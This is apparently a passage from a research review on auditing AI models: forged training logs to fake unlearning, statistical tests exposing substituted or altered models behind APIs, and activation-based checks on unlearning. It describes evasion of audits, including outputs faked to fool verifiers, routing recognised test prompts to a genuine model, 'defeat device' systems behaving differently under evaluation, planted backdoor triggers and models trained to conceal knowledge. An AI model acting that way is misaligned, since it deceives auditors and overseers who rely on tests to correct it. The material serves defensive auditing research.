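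They also prove that suitable batches exist under certain conditions. When a batch is large, its average gradient is usually close to the average over all possible data, so two large batches tend to give similar updates. If σ² measures how much updates vary between single examples and b is the batch size, the chance that a batch's update is more than t from the overall average is at most σ²/(bt²). With σ² = 1, t = 0.1 and b = 10,000, that chance is at most 1%. If two batches' updates are both within t of the average, they are within 2t of each other, so either batch can stand in for the other at a tolerance of 2t. For training runs of limited length, the probability that one dataset can forge another from the same source approaches 1 as the batches grow.

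The strongest version of the theorem assumes a developer who can choose the batch size and draw new data forever. For any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is then part of some larger finite dataset that can be forged using a completely separate dataset. This rules out a general definition of unlearning based on weights or logs, since a definition has to work in every case. The theorem doesn't show that a developer can forge a particular log for the dataset it used, and Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't show what the forgeable examples look like.

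To test the idea, researchers trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. For each step they wanted to forge, they drew random batches without the deleted example and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the remaining error was about one millionth. It stayed below one ten-thousandth when they drew replacements from only 1,000 examples, a sixtieth of the data.

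Thudi and colleagues conclude that developers and auditors have to define unlearning as a procedure that removes a record's influence. The developer must also supply evidence of having carried it out correctly. The finished weights can't provide that evidence because they don't record how the developer obtained them. The same problem arises when someone accuses a developer of having trained on a record. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a model's owner can use forged logs to deny such an accusation.

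### How hard forging is in practice

Forging is harder than the example with one weight suggests. The digit-recognition network in these experiments has tens of thousands of weights, and an exact forgery has to match the average gradient for every one. Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found conditions under which no other batch from the data can produce exactly the same step. An auditor can check these conditions efficiently, and they held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled, including ones the earlier method had classed as forgeable. The two papers disagree because they define a match differently. Thudi and colleagues allow a small error at each step, while Baluta and colleagues allow none. Baluta and colleagues also show that small errors grow during training until the final models differ noticeably.

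Whether an auditor can insist on zero error depends on the hardware. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, reran honest training steps and measured how far the results drifted. For the digit network, the drift was around 10⁻⁸ on the same type of graphics chip and 10⁻⁷ on a different type. They then tried the known forging methods. At ordinary numerical precision, replacing a whole batch produced an error at least 10,000 times the largest honest drift, so an auditor who had measured that drift would easily catch the forgery.

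Replacing a single example in a large batch worked better, because the other examples dominate the average. The error ranged from ten times the honest drift to nearly 100,000 times. With bfloat16, a less precise number format that speeds up training, some forgeries had errors no larger than the drift. But a record normally appears once in every pass through the data, so the developer has to forge it successfully each time. This is hardest when the model still makes large errors on the record, as it often does early in training.

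These results support using training logs as evidence, but the auditor still has to choose how much drift to tolerate. An auditor who measures a drift of 10⁻⁸ on one chip and uses that as the limit could reject an honest developer who used another chip, where Suliman and colleagues saw drift of up to 10⁻⁶. A looser limit makes logs easier to forge. When Suliman and colleagues used the same chip and software and switched off the optimisations that vary the order of calculations, the drift was exactly zero. A developer who records these settings and makes the hardware available therefore lets the auditor apply the strict standard of Baluta and colleagues.

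Better forgeries may also be possible. Suliman and colleagues prove that in fully connected networks, a simple type of neural network, two different single-example batches can never give the same gradient. With larger batches and a small enough first layer, infinitely many batches give the same gradient. However, the forged images generally contain impossible values, such as pixels outside 0 to 255, and nobody has an efficient way to find valid ones. The researchers suspect that no efficient method exists, but they haven't proved it.

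In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) measure how much of the space of possible data would work as a forgery. For simple models, this share shrinks roughly in proportion to the tolerance or faster. For a broad class of other models, it shrinks as a power of the tolerance, and that power rises with the number of dimensions in the data. Random data will therefore almost never work. They argue that a forger would need such unusual data that statistical tests on the batches could expose it. This is less reassuring for a record that has a near-copy elsewhere in the data, because a forger could substitute the copy and it wouldn't look unusual.

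The replies show that an informed auditor with a full log can catch the forging methods researchers have tried. They don't help an auditor who has only the final weights and so has no logged steps to rerun. The test results also come from small models, and the largest in Suliman and colleagues' tests had under six million weights. Rerunning every training step of a leading language model would cost about as much as training it, so an auditor could probably afford to check only a sample of steps.

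Some researchers propose changing the goal of unlearning instead of repairing the proof. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) treats forging as a basic flaw in defining unlearning by comparison with a retrained model, and proposes judging the deployed model's outputs instead. It cites an image generator that drew SpongeBob although its training data contained no pictures of him. Similarly, a language model retrained without a forbidden document might still be able to work out what the document said. For a developer trying to prevent misuse, controlling outputs may well be the better goal. An auditor can test outputs without knowing the training history, but can't tell from them whether knowledge was removed or is being blocked by a filter.

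### What an auditor can do about these limits

Each of these limits assumes that the auditor lacks some piece of information, which the developer can often supply.

The auditor may not know the target. In the hypothetical example, learning it reduced the number of prompts needed per model from over a million to about 350. The developer can share the list of topics in confidence, without publishing a set of dangerous questions, but the auditor also needs a reference model for comparison.

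An auditor may not have the key to a watermark. The distance between two distributions depends on what the tester already knows, so text that looks random to the public can be highly predictable to someone with the key. A watermark can therefore be provably undetectable to users and still easy for a key holder to recognise.

An auditor may not have the model's weights. One who does can use a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to tell when a hidden trigger is active. Srivastava shows that the number of samples this requires depends on the probe's accuracy and the precision the auditor wants, not on how rare the trigger is in test prompts. The auditor does need samples from real use. Changes in activations need careful interpretation, since *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that ordinary updates cause them too. Its method therefore compares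 the data the model was supposed to forget with similar data it was supposed to keep.

A developer can also build the evidence into the model. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) trains the unlearned model so that an auditor can clearly separate the forget set from the retain set by comparing that model with the original. A second component hides this difference in public replies, which might otherwise reveal whose data the developer removed.

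Inside access helps even with some deliberately hidden behaviour. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a secret trigger that someone plants only through the labels on training examples. Any training procedure that teaches the model to recognise the trigger can also be used to learn what the trigger is. An auditor who knows the procedure and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run it again and recover the trigger. The result doesn't cover triggers written directly into the weights, and the auditor still has to find the examples. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a defender can sometimes remove planted behaviour without detecting it, which protects users but leaves an auditor with no evidence that it was there.

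Finally, the auditor may not know the training process, and even full access to the final weights can't make up for that. A full training log helps, especially if the developer commits to parts of it in advance. For example, the developer could commit to the random seed that selects the batches before retraining begins, so that it would no longer be free to pick convenient replacements. An auditor who had kept fingerprints of the old checkpoints would also notice if a supposed retraining run reproduced every one of them. Cryptographic proofs of training can strengthen such checks, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes one designed to resist forging. But Thudi and colleagues warn that proving which data a computation used isn't enough, because a developer can honestly run the computation on batches it chose for the forgery. The auditor also needs evidence of where the data came from.

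## Statistical tests of models served online

Outsiders can compare an online service's replies with those of the model it claims to run without a developer's help. Researchers have mostly done this for open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama. Anyone can download the weights of these models, so an auditor can use the original as the reference model. Many companies sell access to open-weight models, and a company can save money by serving a smaller model or a quantised copy, which stores the weights as less precise numbers.

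Most of these studies look for dishonest or careless sellers, not safety interventions, but the statistical problem is much the same because the auditor has only replies and wants to know whether the reference model could have produced them.

### A two-sample test, step by step

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the method that later studies build on or compete with. It works as follows:

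1. Choose a set of prompts. Their main set had 25, each asking the model to continue a short passage from Wikipedia.
2. Collect about ten replies per prompt from the service and ten from the reference model, using the same settings.
3. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same character. Average this similarity within the reference sample, within the service sample and between the two. The distance is the sum of the two "within" averages minus twice the "between" average.
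4. Mix all the replies together, deal them at random into two groups and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times.
5. Find the share of random deals that gave a distance at least as large as the real one. If this share, the p-value, is below a limit chosen in advance, such as 5%, conclude that the service and the reference differ.

Suppose the prompt is "Name a colour", the reference model answers "red" four times and the service answers "blue" four times. Counting each word as one position, the distance is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. There are 70 ways to assign four of the eight replies to the reference model and the other four to the service. Only two of them separate the colours completely, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 3%. If the reference model had answered "red" three times and "blue" once, and the service had answered "blue" three times and "red" once, 34 of the 70 assignments would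 have given a distance at least as large, and the auditor would need more replies.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves. With ten replies per prompt, it detected quantised and watermarked models 77.4% of the time in the median case. It almost always detected a swap to a model from another family, and it detected swaps between closely related Llama models about 75% of the time. It was much worse at detecting a reduction from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which changes a model's replies very little.

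They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider) from nine companies in summer 2024. Eleven failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some failures were large. Replies from one company's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. But they were also less varied, which a different sampling setting could explain without any change to the weights.

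In an experiment directly relevant to safety interventions, Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on computer code and tested it with the Wikipedia prompts. The test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps, although the prompts had nothing to do with code. The researchers suggest that this could matter for unlearning and model editing, because it is hard to confine the effects of full retraining to one subject.

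### Mixed traffic and honest differences

A seller can make a substitution harder to detect by applying it to only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed replies from a large Llama model with replies from its 8-bit quantised copy. When the copy supplied 20% of the replies, Gao and colleagues' test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, which is the same as its false-positive rate. Even without mixing, classifiers trained to recognise each model's writing style distinguished quantised models from the originals no better than chance.

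*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that makes better use of each request. The auditor sends the service 100 ordinary prompts, once each, and uses a local copy of the model to generate 100 replies to each prompt. For each prompt, the auditor ranks the service's reply among the local ones, using a score based on how unexpected the words are to the local copy. If the service runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to fall at any rank, so a cluster of replies at one end of the ranking is evidence of a change.

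With a modest number of requests, this test caught hidden instructions to ignore safety rules at least 86% of the time. It caught heavily compressed (4-bit) copies of the model 39% to 64% of the time, but lightly compressed (8-bit) copies only 5% to 13% of the time. These rates are averages over every share of replaced traffic from 0% to 100%.

Honest providers can also change a model's replies. They choose their own temperature, a setting that makes word choices more or less random, and may add a system prompt or discourage repeated words. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for these choices by first finding the single temperature that best fits the whole batch of replies. It then counts the replies that would still be very unlikely from the claimed model. It sets the alarm threshold by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible combinations of settings.

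The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 endpoints that the researchers judged honest. They also simulated sellers who replaced 10% of replies with those of a substitute model. With 200 requests, which cost under $0.16, the test caught these sellers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. The test did worst when the substitute was the previous Qwen release, as served by that model's developer. With default settings and longer replies, it never caught this substitute when it supplied 10% of replies, and caught it 7% of the time when it supplied 25%. With fixed settings and short replies, the test caught it 42% and 78% of the time, respectively.

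The same study shows that results depend heavily on whether a test allows for honest variation in settings. When the researchers raised the thresholds of the two older tests to tolerate the same range of settings, neither caught any of the main 10% substitutions. API-TAIL cleared the endpoint run by the model's own developer only because the permitted settings included penalties for repeated words. Gao and colleagues allowed for two levels of numerical precision but not for undisclosed settings, so the 11 failures they found are harder to interpret.

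### Watching a service over time

An auditor can also compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones, which requires no copy of the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers used a shuffling test like the one above to compare their averages. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

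The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They had no independent record of real changes, so some of the 37 may be false alarms. The method also requires token probabilities, and only 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test that doesn't need token probabilities. At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick its most likely token. For some prompts, two tokens are almost tied, and tiny variations in the calculation make the answer alternate between them. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model gives the same answer every time. The researchers found such prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints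 daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. They estimate that hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year.

These methods can detect some interventions that a developer would consider minor. They are much worse at detecting low-rank adaptation, a kind of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, because it changes the model so little. In one small model, one step of low-rank adaptation moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary training. Anthropic listed parameter-efficient fine-tuning among the possible methods for Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

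### Closed models

API-TAIL and the test by Zhu and colleagues require the claimed model's weights, so an outsider can't use them on Claude or GPT. Researchers often test companies that resell access to these closed models by comparing their services with the developer's official one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested unofficial resellers this way, after checking its methods on three honest test services and three that it had set up to cheat. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reports that about 46% of the endpoints in that study failed an identity check, including one sold as GPT-5 whose replies matched a small open-weight model, GLM-4-9B.

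Audits of resellers have become very cheap. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. A model's picks follow stable patterns, so five questions and 250 requests were usually enough to tell 16 open and closed models apart, at a cost of $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. *AgentProv* (2026) instead records which of several equivalent software tools a model selects, on the reasoning that a reseller's added instructions will change the model's wording more than its choice of tools.

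These tests don't help an auditor who suspects the developer itself. If Anthropic weakened Claude's answers, its official service would supply weakened answers as the reference. An auditor could compare the service's current replies with its past ones, but only if they had collected replies before the change. Fable 5's hidden safeguard was there at launch, so there was no earlier public version of the model to compare against.

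Even if an auditor has an earlier sample to compare against, a difference may come from a routine update to the model or its servers, or from a fault. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An outsider who noticed the drop in quality could easily have mistaken it for a deliberate restriction.

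### Changes that affect only rare requests

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* identifies substitute models by asking for random numbers. For pairs of models that are easy to tell apart, the test needed roughly 8 requests when the substitute answered 40% of requests and 64 when it answered 5%. These figures assume the seller chooses at random which requests go to the substitute. A safeguard usually responds to the subject of a request, so a request for random numbers would never trigger one aimed at cyberattacks. For such prompts, the ε in the earlier bound on a tester's advantage is zero, and sending more of them doesn't help.

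The test with ordinary Wikipedia passages would have missed Codex's rerouting for the same reason, since GPT-5.2 answered only the requests that a cybersecurity classifier had flagged. Varied prompts would help only slightly, because a few hundred random requests would probably never trigger a safeguard as rare as the hypothetical one described earlier.

The choice of prompts can affect whether a test detects a change, even one that affects all traffic. One provider's Llama-3.1 8B passed Gao and colleagues' test on Wikipedia passages but failed on programming tasks and general instructions.

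### Services that recognise a test

A seller who recognises an auditor's prompts can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues point out that this defeats any test based on well-known benchmark questions. An hourly request containing only the letter "x" would also be easy to spot. Zhu and colleagues used ordinary user prompts, each sent once, to avoid detection, but they haven't tried their test against a seller who knows exactly how it works.

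In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced the car's emissions during them. Regulators call such a component a defeat device. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) applies the term to AI systems that meet three conditions: some feature of the input distinguishes tests from ordinary use, the system's behaviour changes in response without disclosure, and the change improves the result on the test's stated measure. A filter that openly refuses requests therefore doesn't count, and a hidden safeguard would count only if it made the system look better in tests than in use.

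Ferrara classifies cases by what triggers a change in behaviour, what the change is and where the mechanism came from. The trigger might be the wording of a prompt, the account that sent it or a sign of monitoring. The system might perform better, perform worse or adopt a different manner. An engineer may have built the mechanism, or it may have emerged in training. In 19 of the 30 cases Ferrara plots, the mechanism emerged, but the sample includes only cases that fit the definition, so it can't show how common such cases are.

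The mechanism can also lie outside the model. In April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, where it briefly came second. Meta released a different model to the public under the Maverick name.

Ferrara proposes looking for such behaviour by keeping the task the same and varying one possible cue at a time. An auditor might send the same question from a new account, then reword it, then remove any mention of an evaluation. If only one of these changes makes a large difference, the system is probably responding to that cue. The procedure needs access only to the system's outputs, but Ferrara hasn't yet tested it. It would also miss any cue that the auditor didn't think to vary.

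Independent researchers discovered the discrepancy in Volkswagen's emissions by measuring them on the road. An auditor of an online model could make a similarly direct comparison by collecting prompts and replies from ordinary customers, then sending the same prompts from an account the company knows belongs to an auditor. A consistent difference between the replies would be evidence of special treatment, provided both sets of requests used the same settings and conversation history.

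### What a detected difference means

Replies can differ for trivial reasons. Zhu and colleagues found that the older test flagged one provider's Mistral model every time, while their own test rarely did. The provider had left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. Once the researchers restored the space, the older test flagged the model about 21% of the time.

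Differences between honestly served copies of a model may be normal. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* could distinguish the providers in 14 of 15 pairs serving the same open-weight model, and attributes the differences to quantisation and the software that runs the model. Miao and colleagues state that their test can't distinguish a substituted model from added search results, tools or other changes to the service. Both methods can identify a likely substitute, but only by comparing the replies with those of models the auditor has already sampled. Neither has an equivalent library of steering vectors, unlearning procedures or hidden instructions.

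A provider's records can sometimes explain a change that a statistical test detects. One of the eight changes that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detected matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to a newer one. The notice gave the cause of a change that the test had dated. Proof of which weights produced a reply would partly establish the cause without relying on such a notice.

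In the earlier study of token probabilities, the researchers asked several providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly. After four months of hourly measurements, the researchers could date 37 apparent changes but had no confirmed explanation for any of them.

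## Experiments on unlearned models

A statistical test of an online service can show that its replies have changed, but rarely why. In a laboratory, researchers make the change themselves, so they know what result a test should give. Several teams have run such experiments to find out whether unlearning leaves traces, and whether a trace means the knowledge is gone.

### What unlearning methods optimise

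Many unlearning methods adjust the model's weights, θ, to make this sum as small as possible:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ, D_f) + λ · L_retain(θ, D_r)

D_f is the forget set, D_r is the retain set, and λ controls how much the retain set counts. The forget term shrinks as the model gets worse on the forget set. Gradient ascent is the most direct method. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) penalises the model for giving forget-set text as much probability as the original model did. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) instead pushes the model's activations on forget-set text towards a fixed random vector.

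The retain term is meant to make the intervention invisible on the retain set. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, describe two common versions of it. The first is the model's ordinary training error on the retain set. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model's predictions and the original's, a measure of difference that is zero only if both models give every token the same probability. Reducing this divergence to zero would make M₁(x) = M₀(x) for every prompt x in the retain set, which is the strongest form of the claim that nothing else has changed.

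Training usually leaves the KL divergence above zero, because the two loss terms pull the same weights in different directions. The retain set also covers only some of the prompts that people will send. Small differences add up over a long reply. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). If the KL divergence averages 0.0002 per token, it totals 0.02 over a 100-token reply, which allows a total variation distance of up to 0.1. A single reply could then give a tester an advantage of up to 0.1, although no reader would notice anything odd.

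The usual quality checks are too coarse to detect such differences. *BLADE* (2026), for example, has a judge score the unlearned model's answers to retained questions from 0 to 2 for accuracy and from 0 to 2 for fluency. A model could get full marks on every question and still word its answers differently from the original model.

### Recognising an unlearned model

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell unlearned models from the originals. The best classifiers were right more than 90% of the time, even on prompts unrelated to the removed knowledge.

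According to *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a summary on the paper-review site Papernotes, the researchers used RMU and NPO to remove hazardous knowledge from each of four open-weight models: Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B (7B means 7 billion weights). They then asked the original and unlearned versions the same questions. Some questions came from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and others came from general tests and ordinary chat.

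One kind of classifier used only the text of a reply. A separate language model turned the text into a vector, and a small two-layer neural network labeled the vector "original" or "unlearned". Another kind used the activations from which the tested model computes its token probabilities, so it needed partial access to that model's internals.

NPO was easy to recognise from text alone. The text classifier was right in 99% to 100% of cases on Zephyr-7B, because NPO had damaged the model's replies on all subjects. RMU was harder to recognise from text. On general-knowledge questions, the text classifier was right 54% of the time for Zephyr-7B (close to chance), 79% for Llama-3.1-8B and 96% for Yi-34B. With activations, accuracy was generally above 90% for all four models.

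Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to detect, but the evidence is thin because the four models come from different families. Wizwand's benchmark list, *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, gives 77% for Qwen2.5-14B, slightly less than for the smaller Llama model.

These figures appear to be for single replies, but an auditor can collect many. If a classifier is right 79% of the time for both versions and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 replies is right more than 99% of the time. More replies wouldn't help much with Zephyr-7B, where the text classifier may have done no better than chance.

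The choice of training examples mattered more than the classifier's design. When the researchers trained the Llama classifier only on replies to hazardous questions, its accuracy on general questions fell from 79% to 52%. It had presumably learned to spot the incoherent replies that unlearned models give only to hazardous questions. Training it on replies to an even mix of hazardous and general questions fixed this.

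Chen and colleagues located the traces using singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. NPO had shifted the final layer's activations along the main direction. RMU had caused such a shift in the earlier layers it modified, but not in the final layer. In Yi-34B, the shift appeared in layers 13 to 15, even for a question about clustering algorithms that both versions answered correctly. An inspector who applied this analysis only to the final layer would have missed it.

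The researchers could also separate the two versions of Zephyr-7B in the final layer with a method that plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions. This is weaker evidence because the method used the labels "original" and "unlearned" to arrange the points.

Training such a classifier requires replies from both versions of a model, so an auditor without a reference model has to hope that a classifier trained on another model will work. According to Papernotes, classifiers trained on three of the models transferred reasonably well, but the one trained on Llama transferred poorly. A classifier with two categories also has to put every model into one of them, so before accepting "unlearned" as a finding, the auditor would need to know how it treats a model that a developer has fine-tuned for some other purpose.

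### Finding out what a developer removed

In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) assumed that the tester already knows a model has undergone unlearning and wants to know what it was meant to forget. Membership inference means working out whether a particular example belongs to a dataset, usually the training set but here the forget set.

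The researchers prepared 258 versions of Llama-2-7B with low-rank adaptation, which stores the change in a small set of extra weights called an adapter. In the main experiment, each of 101 models had unlearned one question and its answer. The tester received five questions and had to pick the unlearned one. The results below are from *FUMA*, another version of the paper, named after the test (Forensic Unlearning Membership Attacks).

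| What the tester used | Access needed | Right on first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 20% |
| GPT-4's reading of the model's answers | Replies | 22.5% |
| The model's error on its own answers | Token probabilities | 22.7% |
| Size of the gradient for each question | Weights | 40.5% |
| Rise in error compared with the original model | Token probabilities from both models | 49.3% |
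| Gradient in the adapter relative to the rest of the model | Weights, with the adapter stored separately | 99% |

Gradients help because unlearning raises the error on one question but not on similar ones. The error therefore rises steeply near that question, and the gradient measures this steepness. The error itself is less informative, since a hard question can have a high error without any unlearning. Subtracting the original model's error removes much of the variation caused by difficulty, which is why a reference model more than doubled the tester's success without access to the weights.

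The 99% method also worked on larger sets and was right 98% of the time with 1,000 candidate questions. In a separate test on 30 models, the tester narrowed 2,878 questions down to three topics and then found the right question 90% of the time.

These results depend heavily on the adapter. An inspector who finds one stored separately can already see that someone has changed the model. If the developer merges the adapter into the main weights before release, the inspector can no longer compare the adapter with the model. Gradients from the non-adapter layers alone identified the right question 33% of the time, which is probably a better guide to what an inspector could expect. The training was also unusually intense, with 600 passes over one question and answer. The paper tried four unlearning methods but used only one, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained data, for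 its main experiments.

More unlearning made the traces clearer. When the researchers removed 20 questions on a topic instead of one, the best score's lead over the runner-up became about 20 times as large. Longer training also increased the lead. For this method at least, a developer who removes knowledge more thoroughly leaves better evidence of what was removed.

### Traces as leaks and as evidence

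Both teams present traces of unlearning as a security problem. Chen and colleagues warn that someone who recognises an unlearned model could then reconstruct the forgotten information. *FUMA* calls for methods that "erase all evidence it was ever present". Suppose a man asks a company to remove an old news story about his arrest from its model. Anyone with the model's weights and a list of names could discover that the company had unlearned something about him, which might draw more attention to him than the story did.

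An auditor checking that the company kept its promise would want this trace. *FUMA* mentions both auditors and attackers among the people who might search a model for unlearned material. The conflict is milder for hazardous knowledge than for personal data, where the subject is often secret. A company that removes virology has little reason to hide the subject and may well announce it.

A developer can ease the conflict by controlling who gets the access that a test requires. In Deepak and colleagues' experiment, the tester did little better than chance with only the model's replies but was almost always right with access to its weights. A developer could therefore let an auditor look for the trace without exposing it to the public, but only if it hasn't published the weights.

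### Passing a test without unlearning

Even a clear trace shows only that someone changed the model in a way that affected the target, not that the knowledge is gone. Outputs are worse evidence because the developer controls them.

*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* tested how easily a dishonest provider could exploit this control. The experiments used image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category such as "cat" or "lorry". A class request asks the provider to remove every picture of one category or person, and a sample request asks it to remove particular pictures. The paper tried three verification methods, which used the model's outputs to measure its accuracy on the forgotten pictures, find signs that the pictures had been in the training set, and detect changes in its predictions after the supposed unlearning.

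The researchers made the outputs look as they should after unlearning, while leaving the internal representations of the pictures unchanged. This fooled the verifiers in 97.0% of trials for class requests and 97.7% for sample requests. The lowest rate for any verifier on any of the three datasets was 94.2%. Accuracy on the remaining pictures held up, so a check for side effects wouldn't have exposed the deception either.

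*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a provider can preserve information from data it claims to have removed and still pass two checks meant to confirm that it retrained its model without that data. In the first check, people plant distinctive examples in the data, ask for their removal and test whether the model still responds to them. In the second, they rerun the retraining steps that the provider recorded.

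This goes further than the forging result described earlier because it applies even to a replay that allows no numerical error, which would catch ordinary forgeries.

### Comparing activations before and after

*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* proposes examining what happens inside the model instead. The auditor runs the forgotten pictures through the original model and the supposedly unlearned one and records their activations. The auditor doesn't need weights, gradients or training logs. For each picture, the method calculates four quantities:

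- Activation route shift measures how far the set of strongly active units has changed.
- Representation shift is the cosine distance between the old and new activation vectors, which depends on the angle between them and not on their length.
- The neighbourhood persistence gap measures how many of the picture's nearest neighbours have changed. Suppose the five reference pictures with the most similar activations were A, B, C, D and E, and are now A, B, C, F and G. Three of the seven pictures appear in both groups, so the gap is 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57.
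- Manifold rank drop measures whether the picture has become less typical of its category. It compares the picture's similarity to its nearest neighbours in the category with the same figure for other pictures, and records how far its rank has fallen.

A picture can score high on one measure and low on another. For instance, if all the activations rotate together, the representation shift is large but every picture keeps the same neighbours.

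To account for ordinary updates, the auditor also tests an equal number of retained pictures as matched controls. For sample requests, these come from the same categories as the forgotten pictures. The auditor subtracts the average change in the controls from the average change in the forgotten pictures, then shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained", as in the tests of online services, to check whether the remaining difference could be due to chance. The auditor accepts the provider's claim only if at least two of the four measures indicate unlearning.

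It correctly accepted 98.9% of genuine class removals and 94.9% of genuine sample removals, and rejected 99.5% of deceptive class submissions and 99.8% of deceptive sample submissions. Without the controls, accuracy in one set of trials fell from 99.1% to 84.2% for class requests and from 95.7% to 77.4% for sample requests.

The researchers also checked whether the method would mistake other changes for unlearning. They tested models trained further on all their data, models made to unlearn the wrong pictures, and models given extra training on the pictures they were supposed to forget. The method rejected at least 92.9% of the models in each case. This improves on a test that can only detect whether a model has changed.

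Partial removal was harder to catch. The method accepted the provider's claim in at most 6.8% of trials when the provider had removed only a quarter of the requested data, but when the provider had removed three quarters, the method accepted the claim for 84.2% of class requests and 64.7% of sample requests.

Nobody has yet shown that these rates carry over to language models. An image of one person belongs to a clear category, while a fact about virology may be spread over thousands of documents and connected to much that the model should keep. The paper also assumes that the software extracts the activations accurately and that the provider has submitted the right models. A provider who could fake the activations could mislead the auditor, as could one who controls the outputs. The auditor also needs the forgotten data to run the test, which is awkward if someone has asked for its deletion.

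### Telling hidden knowledge from missing knowledge

Researchers have tried to detect from a language model's activations whether it recognises something it won't say. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) gives each model a recognition score. In a model trained to conceal what it knew, the score was 0.85 for questions whose answers it concealed and 0.30 for questions whose answers it didn't know. The score was also high in two models that other researchers had built to withhold answers, one with a password and one with a safety method that interrupts harmful replies.

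RMU, by contrast, reduced the recognition score in Google's Gemma-2-9B from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for unknown items. When a model fails a question about viruses, an auditor could use this difference to rule out one explanation, that the model knows the answer and is withholding it.

In the same experiments, unlearning only cybersecurity also lowered the score for biology from 0.91 to 0.68 and the score for chemistry from 0.76 to 0.51. The paper counts both subjects as still readable, but the drops are large for a change that was not supposed to affect them.

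A low recognition score doesn't prove that the knowledge has left the weights. RMU scrambles activations, and the score depends on activations, so RMU could lower the score without removing the knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes experiments which suggest that this happens. Researchers removed certain directions from an unlearned model's activations, which raised its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. They didn't change any weights, so the knowledge must still have been there.

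An auditor can also look for knowledge in the weights. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong and colleagues (2025) located vectors in the weights that represented specific concepts and compared them before and after unlearning. Existing methods barely changed these vectors but mostly stopped the model from using them. When the researchers damaged the vectors directly, the model lost the associated knowledge and became harder to manipulate into revealing it. An earlier version, *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, describes a benchmark of hundreds of such concepts in two open-weight models. An auditor who found a vector still intact could use it to refute a claim that the knowledge had been removed. A changed vector would be weaker evidence of success, because the model might also store the knowledge elsewhere.

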